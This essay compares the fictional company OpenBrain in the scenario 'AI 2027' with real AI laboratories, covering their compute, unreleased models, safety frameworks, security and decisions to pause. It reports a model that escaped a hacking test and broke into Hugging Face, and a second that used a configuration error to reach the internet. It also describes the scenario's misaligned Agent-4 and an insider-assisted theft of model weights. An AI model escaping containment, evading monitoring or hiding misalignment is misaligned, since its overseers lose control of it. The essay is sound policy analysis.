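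The companies also seem to be getting their own money and chips. In September, headlines on the page of The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* reported a $30 billion loan for ByteDance and a DeepSeek plan to order a large number of Huawei chips for a new datacentre. Companies that expected to pool everything within a year would have less reason to seek their own loans and chips. This isn't strong evidence, because the merger in the scenario begins with a way for companies to share information, which the Chinese government might not announce. Early in 2026, traders on Manifold gave a 9% chance that the Communist Party would nationalize AI research by the end of the year.

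A merged company would also have less compute than the scenario assumes. *AI 2027* gives China about 12% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, and that their share had been falling. Their chips came to about a million H100-equivalents, so a company with all of them would have had roughly as much compute as Meta's AI laboratory. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, which would narrow the difference.

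The scenario was more accurate about how far behind China would be. In it, DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026. In October, Epoch AI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best downloadable model on Epoch's index of hacking ability, matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. The index covers only one skill, but Z.ai reached that level without the rest of the country's researchers or chips.

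### Models the public can't see

None of this would impress someone who thinks the real lead is hidden, since the index mostly covers models that people can buy.

The best evidence for a hidden lead is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners in April 2026. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates how long a software task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate falls below 80%. Its estimate was about three hours for Mythos Preview and 90 minutes for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had come out seven weeks earlier. On METR's recent trend, that doubling would have taken five to six months, so Mythos Preview was about four months ahead of the trend. That's within the three-to-nine-month lead that *AI 2027* gives OpenBrain. But METR could only compare Mythos Preview with models it had tested, and OpenAI and Google may have had better ones that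 they hadn't shown anyone.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows that in July the company was running training experiments with models it called Astra, about four months before GPT-6.2 Astra appears in the November rankings. On 7 August, however, OpenAI found early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities and restricted it to more secure research systems. In the following week, computing power for Astra experiments fell by 59%, and researchers moved most of the freed computing power to other models.

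Unreleased models could give one company a lead like OpenBrain's only if it held them back for longer than its rivals did. If Anthropic were a month ahead in public and kept its best model private for three months, while OpenAI kept its own private for one, Anthropic's real lead would be three months. If both waited three months, the real lead would still be one month, and the public rankings would be out of date. Starting from the gap of zero to two months that AI Futures Project estimated in early 2026, the leader would have to hold its models back one to three months longer than its nearest rival to reach the bottom of OpenBrain's range. Mythos Preview shows that a company might do this with one model, but in *AI 2027* OpenBrain does it with several in a row.

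### Whether AI has started to speed up research

Another defence of OpenBrain is that it's too early to judge whether one company leads. The company's lead is supposed to become decisive when AI does much of the research, and *AI 2027* has a research progress multiplier of only about 1.9 at the end of 2026.

The evidence on whether AI speeds up coding is mixed. In METR's randomized trial, open-source developers took longer when they were allowed to use the AI coding tools of early 2025. Anthropic's staff reported working faster with AI in the company's survey, but even if AI doubled their coding speed, research as a whole would have sped up by less. Suppose coding takes up 40% of a researcher's time. Doubling its speed cuts that to 20% of the original time, while everything else still takes 60%, so the research goes 1.25 times as fast. If AI made coding instant, the research would still go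 only 1.67 times as fast.

OpenAI has published more detail about its own researchers. Before June 2026, its AI agents worked fewer hours in total than its human researchers. By mid-August, the agents were doing 3.1 standard working days for every day of human work, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Each researcher who ran experiments was running more of them than ever, although the company also had more compute.

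OpenAI expects progress to speed up by less than these figures suggest, and it doesn't give an overall multiplier. Agents still needed a lot of help. In the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Agents also did very little high-level planning.

So AI's share of the work is growing quickly inside at least one company. The defence depends on this, but it also depends on one company benefiting much more than its rivals, and there's no good evidence of that yet. Anthropic asked its staff how much faster they coded, while OpenAI counted what its agents did, so we can't use their figures to tell who is ahead. OpenAI used agents heavily in August, but GPT-6.2 was still poorly received a few months later.

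This defence can't justify the lead that OpenBrain already has in late 2025, but a leader could still emerge later. AI Futures Project now expects the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence to happen between mid-2028 and mid-2030, if progress continues at its 2025 pace and after allowing for slower growth in compute. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If a research lead compounds as the scenario describes, the gap between the best and second-best companies should start to widen around then.

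### Which company the authors graded

When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the 2025 part of the scenario, they found its measurable predictions coming true at about 65% of the expected pace. They took their evidence from whichever company suited each prediction. They used OpenAI's revenue and valuation, but for coding they used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which had the best score on a test of fixing real software problems (74.5%, when they had predicted 85% by mid-2025). xAI was the source of a possible exception to their forecast that there would be no more extreme incidents of AI misbehaviour.

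| | Company in the grading of 2025 | Closest match in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | OpenAI | OpenAI; Anthropic has already outgrown the prediction |
| Valuation | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Best public model | Anthropic, for coding | Anthropic or Google, depending on the month |
| Compute | OpenAI, for the largest training run | OpenAI and Anthropic about equally |
| Research speed-up | Anthropic, from its staff survey | Unclear |
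| A lead of 3–9 months | No company named | None |

Taking the best result on each measure is a sensible way to find out how fast AI is improving, since the best coding score in the world shows the industry's progress whichever company achieves it. It's a poor way to find out whether a company like OpenBrain exists, because combining the best results from different companies describes a company stronger than any real one.

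FutureSearch, a forecasting company whose staff helped to write the timelines forecast behind *AI 2027*, ranked five developers early in 2026 on models, data, compute, talent and the automation of research. In its report, *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026*, a company that came first on all five would have an average rank of 1. Google had the best average, 2.0, helped by first place on data and compute. Anthropic averaged 2.6 because it was first on the other three but last on data and compute. OpenAI wasn't first on any of the five. The report still picked Anthropic to finish the year in front, on the view that talent and automated research matter most.

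If one company has to represent OpenBrain, OpenAI fits best in 2025 and Anthropic in 2026. A scenario that followed the real leader would have had to switch from OpenAI to Anthropic halfway through.

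## Whether differences between laboratories would change the story

OpenAI was the closest match for OpenBrain in 2025 and Anthropic in 2026, but the change matters to the plot only if the two companies would act differently in OpenBrain's place. Three of OpenBrain's decisions shape most of *AI 2027*. OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 in-house to speed up its own research, guards the model too weakly to stop Chinese spies from stealing it, and has to choose whether to slow down when its safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is misaligned.

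Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published safety frameworks, which list the dangerous abilities a company tests for and the precautions it will take if a model has them. But these are promises, and companies have rewritten several of the frameworks since 2025, so where there is a record of a company's conduct, it is better evidence of what the company would do. Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec are less useful because they describe how a model should behave, not what the company should do when it misbehaves.

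### How the companies score

The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), released in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators, from tests for dangerous abilities to protection for whistleblowers. Seven independent experts read evidence gathered up to 3 June and graded the companies in six areas. The institute converted the letter grades to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, and averaged them. The table also includes the overall scores from the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published the previous December. It leaves out Mistral, a French company that joined the index in 2026 and came last.

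| | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety framework | Governance | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | B- | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | C- | D |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | C- | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- | F | F |
| Alibaba | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | D | F | F |
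| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | F | F |

Anthropic is about two-thirds of a letter grade ahead of Google DeepMind and two grades ahead of xAI. A composite of the top three would hide much smaller differences than one that included xAI. The top three are also close on existential safety, the area most relevant to Agent-4. It covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, and the reviewers thought none of the three had an adequate plan.

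The scores partly measure openness, because companies decide what to disclose and a secretive company with good practices can look the same as a careless one. xAI didn't answer the institute's survey this time, which may explain some of its fall. Nobody could convert these grades into chances of failure like the illustrative 5% to 45% for four laboratories, because the experts graded practices rather than estimating risks.

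A company with a strict-sounding rule isn't necessarily careful, either. xAI sets a far lower limit on harm than OpenAI does. Its framework is meant to prevent events that could kill more than 100 people or do over $1 billion of damage, while OpenAI counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs hundreds of billions of dollars. But the institute found no procedure linking a breach of xAI's thresholds to a decision about releasing the model.

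### Keeping the best model in-house

In *AI 2027*, the only people who know what Agent-2 can do are the team working on it, OpenBrain's leaders and security staff, a few dozen American officials and the Chinese spies. OpenBrain has agreed to show its models to Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, but it counts only public release as deployment, so the institute doesn't see models that OpenBrain uses only internally.

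Some real frameworks leave a similar gap. The document Anthropic wrote to satisfy new laws applies mainly to models it releases, and other procedures for some internal uses are still in development. Its separate Responsible Scaling Policy goes further. Google DeepMind's precautions against misuse apply only to outside release, but its precautions against misaligned or research-automating models also cover risky internal use. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* includes AI self-improvement among the risks it tracks. Once a model reaches the highest danger level, called Critical, the framework requires extra safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. Agent-2 triples the speed of OpenBrain's work on algorithms, which probably wouldn't be enough to reach that level.

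In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each held back a model that was unusually good at hacking. Anthropic let only selected partners use Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of unknown flaws in almost every major operating system and browser, sometimes for under $50 a run. OpenAI restricted Astra to its more secure research systems. Both companies were open about what their models could do. OpenAI told the public in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra, a day after reaching that conclusion. If OpenBrain had done the same with Agent-2, the public argument about its secret models might have started nine months earlier, in January 2027.

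OpenAI has behaved much like OpenBrain in the timing of its outside testing. It told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers finished their work only after a period of broad internal use. No other company disclosed how its outside testing relates to internal use, so OpenAI may be typical or even better than average.

The American government has also been less predictable than the one in the story, which adds security requirements to OpenBrain's contract but lets the company carry on. In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor to Mythos with more safeguards, and the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it within days, citing national security. OpenAI's Sol model later faced similar restrictions. Any company that wants to release its best model may therefore have to keep it in-house.

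The clearest difference comes from China. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and let anyone download it from 4 November. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement it could have had.

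Anthropic could limit Mythos Preview to partners it trusted because the model ran on computers that Anthropic controlled. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't take it back, so Moonshot had to weaken its model before releasing it. An 81% score suggests Moonshot didn't weaken the model by much. If the leading company routinely published its models, its rivals could use them to speed up their own research a few weeks later, and OpenBrain's lead would be much harder to explain.

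So OpenBrain is a fair composite of Anthropic and OpenAI here, provided the leader sells access to its models and doesn't publish them. It's less clear whether the companies share OpenBrain's motive, since OpenBrain holds Agent-2 back mostly to concentrate on research. OpenAI does use AI heavily for research (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*), but it cut back its experiments with Astra after deciding the model might be dangerous. There's no comparable public record of how much research Anthropic did with Mythos Preview while others couldn't use it.

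### Guarding the model

The research organisation RAND grades the security of AI companies from SL1 to SL5. OpenBrain starts 2026 at SL2 and reaches SL3 by the middle of the year, which should protect it from insiders and the best criminal hackers but not from a determined government. China then steals Agent-2 with the help, perhaps unwitting, of someone with administrator access. The attackers copy about 4% of the model from each of some 25 servers, so that no single transfer looks very large, and they finish in under two hours.

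Google DeepMind's framework has the clearest rules for comparison. It recommends SL3 for a model that greatly accelerates AI research and SL4 for one that automates it. Agent-2 accelerates research but still needs human managers, so the framework would probably recommend SL3, the level OpenBrain already has when spies steal the model. Google DeepMind could follow its own recommendation and still lose the model in the same way, because it wouldn't need SL4 until Agent-3 or Agent-4, after the theft.

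Anthropic's rules don't cover the method the spies use. In May 2025, the month it began selling Claude Opus 4, Anthropic changed a footnote about which attackers its main security standard had to stop. According to its record of the changes, the standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and anyone a state had compromised. An administrator whom Chinese intelligence had recruited or coerced would fall under that exclusion.

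Still, Anthropic may do more than the standard requires. Its plans from October 2024 included requiring several people to approve access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and planting fake weights to catch thieves. If Anthropic carried out the first plan well, one administrator wouldn't be enough. But the plans weren't binding. Since February 2026 Anthropic has treated SL4 as a recommendation for the whole industry, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, although it didn't lower its existing protections.

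The best evidence of an actual failure comes from OpenAI, and it involves a model escaping rather than being stolen. In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI system escaped from a test of its hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's researchers took about a week to notice, according to 杨 in *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*. The company had monitoring tools that could have caught the escape, but it hadn't used them for that test because it underestimated the system.

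OpenAI then isolated its riskier research from the internet and let fewer people and programs keep permanent access to sensitive systems. Those changes should also make theft harder. Yet in September another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. Two failures in one year suggest that OpenAI's security had serious weaknesses, but Anthropic or Google may have had failures that aren't public.

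The Future of Life Institute doesn't grade laboratories' protection against theft, because companies rarely disclose enough about it. The laboratories may differ greatly. Google owns its datacentres, for example, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, so the datacentre owners' employees might also be able to help a spy. But Google has a huge workforce of its own to watch.

With so little evidence, it's reasonable for *AI 2027* to use one company with typical security. The theft depends on OpenBrain being vulnerable to a government and an insider, and no company's published rules clearly rule that out. If the leading company published its weights, the theft would be unnecessary because China could download the model.

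### Slowing down on signs of misalignment

OpenBrain makes this choice twice. In September 2027 its safety team asks to stop using Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3. The company's leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is close behind, so they carry on. In October, after the leak, the Oversight Committee decides again. If it votes to continue, OpenBrain applies some quick fixes that make the warning signs disappear. If it votes to slow down, OpenBrain brings in dozens of outside researchers and eventually trains a safer model, which speeds up research by a factor of only 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4.

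#### What the frameworks require

On paper, OpenAI would have to stop even if Agent-4 seemed well behaved. Its April 2025 framework classifies a superhuman AI research scientist as a Critical danger, along with a sustained fivefold speed-up in AI progress compared with 2024. Agent-4 is better than any human at AI research, and OpenBrain's overall progress is already about five times faster than normal in June. At that level, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI hadn't yet specified them.

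OpenAI can get around its own rule. Its leaders can overrule the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews these risks. The company can also relax its safeguards if a rival releases something dangerous without similar protection, as long as it says so publicly, stays more protective than the rival and doesn't increase the overall risk of severe harm. DeepCent's progress alone might not satisfy those conditions, but OpenBrain's executives would surely argue that it did.

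Anthropic used to have the firmer promise. Under its old Responsible Scaling Policy, it would stop developing a model if it couldn't put the required protections in place. Anthropic (2026) replaced the policy on 24 February with a version that dropped that commitment. One executive told *TIME* that unilateral promises made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In April the company clarified that it was still free to pause whenever it thought it should.

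Many people who had trusted the promise were angry. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled more than a dozen times when Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding. Anthropic's defenders can reply with almost exactly the argument OpenBrain's leaders give their safety team, which is that a company that stops alone may just hand the lead to a less careful one.

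According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind has effectively cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and Meta has weakened its own. The Chinese companies in the index haven't published frameworks of this kind. Readers with only these documents to go by might therefore expect OpenAI to be slightly more likely to stop than the others.

#### What OpenAI did in 2026

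OpenAI did slow down, as it reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026). It paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until it had more evidence that its models were aligned. The Hugging Face break-in was one reason, but Sam Altman also cited several observations that showed varying degrees of misalignment, and said that the models were improving faster than researchers had expected.

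These measures went further than the quick fixes in the race ending. OpenAI moved researchers and computing power to alignment and monitoring. It began checking every tool-using training run for models at least as capable as Sol, which took an estimated amount of computing power equal to about 20% of that used to run those models. After the September incident, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models and resumed in October.

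A company can therefore slow down without a law or a treaty, even in a close race with Anthropic ahead of it in the public rankings. That counts against the idea that competition leaves companies no choice. Some of the new protections also went beyond what OpenAI's framework required, which suggests that written policy is a poor guide to how a company will act.

But OpenAI had an easier decision than OpenBrain. Its system had broken into another company's computers, which is much harder to explain away than suspicious readings from inside a model. The pauses lasted weeks, and GPT-6.2 Astra still reached the public by November. OpenBrain might need to pause for several months, and most of its research depends on the model it would have to stop using. OpenAI's conduct makes the slowdown ending more believable, but we can't infer that OpenAI would also stop if it had weaker evidence and much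 more to lose.

There's no equally close test of Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Anthropic kept a smaller promise in February 2026, when it published a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work. It had decided that the model didn't cross the threshold for requiring a full safety case, but admitted that it was getting harder to be sure. Publishing a report is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead, so it shows only that Anthropic takes the problem seriously enough to study it.

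### Why any leader might do the same

The strongest argument for a composite company is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened their pledges to pause alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) even has an appendix about competitors. If four companies with different histories respond similarly to a race, an author loses little by describing one company under the same pressure.

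They have also made similar offers to stop. Within days of each other in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing, and the head of Google DeepMind said he'd support a pause. But every proposal depended on well-funded rivals in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time under terms everyone could verify. In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went a little further and called for a voluntary slowdown as well as mandatory rules. None of these statements covers what OpenBrain should do if DeepCent refused.

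Staff also carry ideas between companies. OpenBrain's alignment plan follows one that Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever set out at OpenAI in 2023. Leike moved to Anthropic the following year. An author could reasonably give either company the same plan, and both might miss any flaw in it.

The law is making the laboratories' paperwork more alike. California requires large developers to publish frameworks with thresholds for catastrophic risk, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May to show how it meets the new rules in California and the European Union. Companies with similar documents can still behave differently, but the similarity gives an author less reason to invent a different rulebook for each company.

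Companies under the same pressure don't always give way to the same extent. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all dropped their bans on military work. Yet Anthropic later refused to let the Pentagon use its model without restrictions and lost the contract. In *AI 2027*, the Defense Department steadily expands its work with OpenBrain, and the President protects the company from regulation. If the leading company had recently fallen out with the Pentagon, the President might have been less willing to give it most of its rivals' chips.

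The resignations of 2026 also support both sides. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left OpenAI. Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026) quotes him calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

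People with such different jobs can't give us a fair comparison of the two companies, but Coxon at least thought the same criticism applied to both. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, went further in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), which urged safety-minded staff to leave all the leading developers. If many of them follow his advice, every company will have fewer people who might find the evidence against an Agent-4 or write the memo about it. If they leave mainly one company, an Agent-4 there will be more likely to go undetected or unreported.

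Whoever finds the evidence also has to get it to someone who'll act. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published their whistleblowing policies. Meta shared some details of its policy with the Future of Life Institute, but reviewers marked Meta down for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising the company. In the story, the leak leads to the committee and much of the public pressure to slow down. At a company where staff were more afraid to speak, there might have been no leak, and so no further decision after the one OpenBrain made in September.

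### Who would make the decision

The companies' legal structures differ more than their pause policies do. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. It also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose members have no financial stake in the company. Under the April 2026 version of its policy, the chief executive needs explicit approval from both the board and the trust to approve a risky step if comparisons with competitors play a major part in the case for it.

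OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 mainly because DeepCent is two months behind, so that rule would probably apply. A trust that took its job seriously could stop Anthropic in September, before any leak. It could also accept the argument about China, as six of the ten committee members do in the race ending. Nobody outside the company knows how the trust would behave under that much pressure.

OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation, under the control of a nonprofit foundation. Terms it agreed with Delaware's attorney general in 2025 let a safety committee at the foundation stop a model's release. But OpenBrain never releases Agent-4, so the power to stop a release might not be enough. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, an ordinary company. The Future of Life Institute couldn't tell which internal body, if any, could halt deployment there without the executives' agreement. The institute also found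 that Meta's framework gives the board no power over deployment.

Small differences in how cautious these people are could change the ending, because the vote is 6–4 in both versions and only two members have to switch. Suppose ten members vote independently, each with a 40% chance of voting to slow down, and six votes are needed. The committee would slow down about 17% of the time. If five of the ten came from a more cautious company and each had a 60% chance instead, it would slow down about 37% of the time. These numbers are only illustrative, and real members would influence one another, but the company's identity could matter a lot even if racing remained the more likely outcome.

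OpenBrain is least satisfactory as a stand-in for this decision. The pressure to continue would be similar at any leading company, so the race ending doesn't need a uniquely reckless company. But a composite can't show whether Anthropic's trust would refuse, or whether OpenAI would repeat what it did in August 2026. By October 2027 the government would also have several votes on the committee, and those votes would depend more on the President than on which company was ahead.
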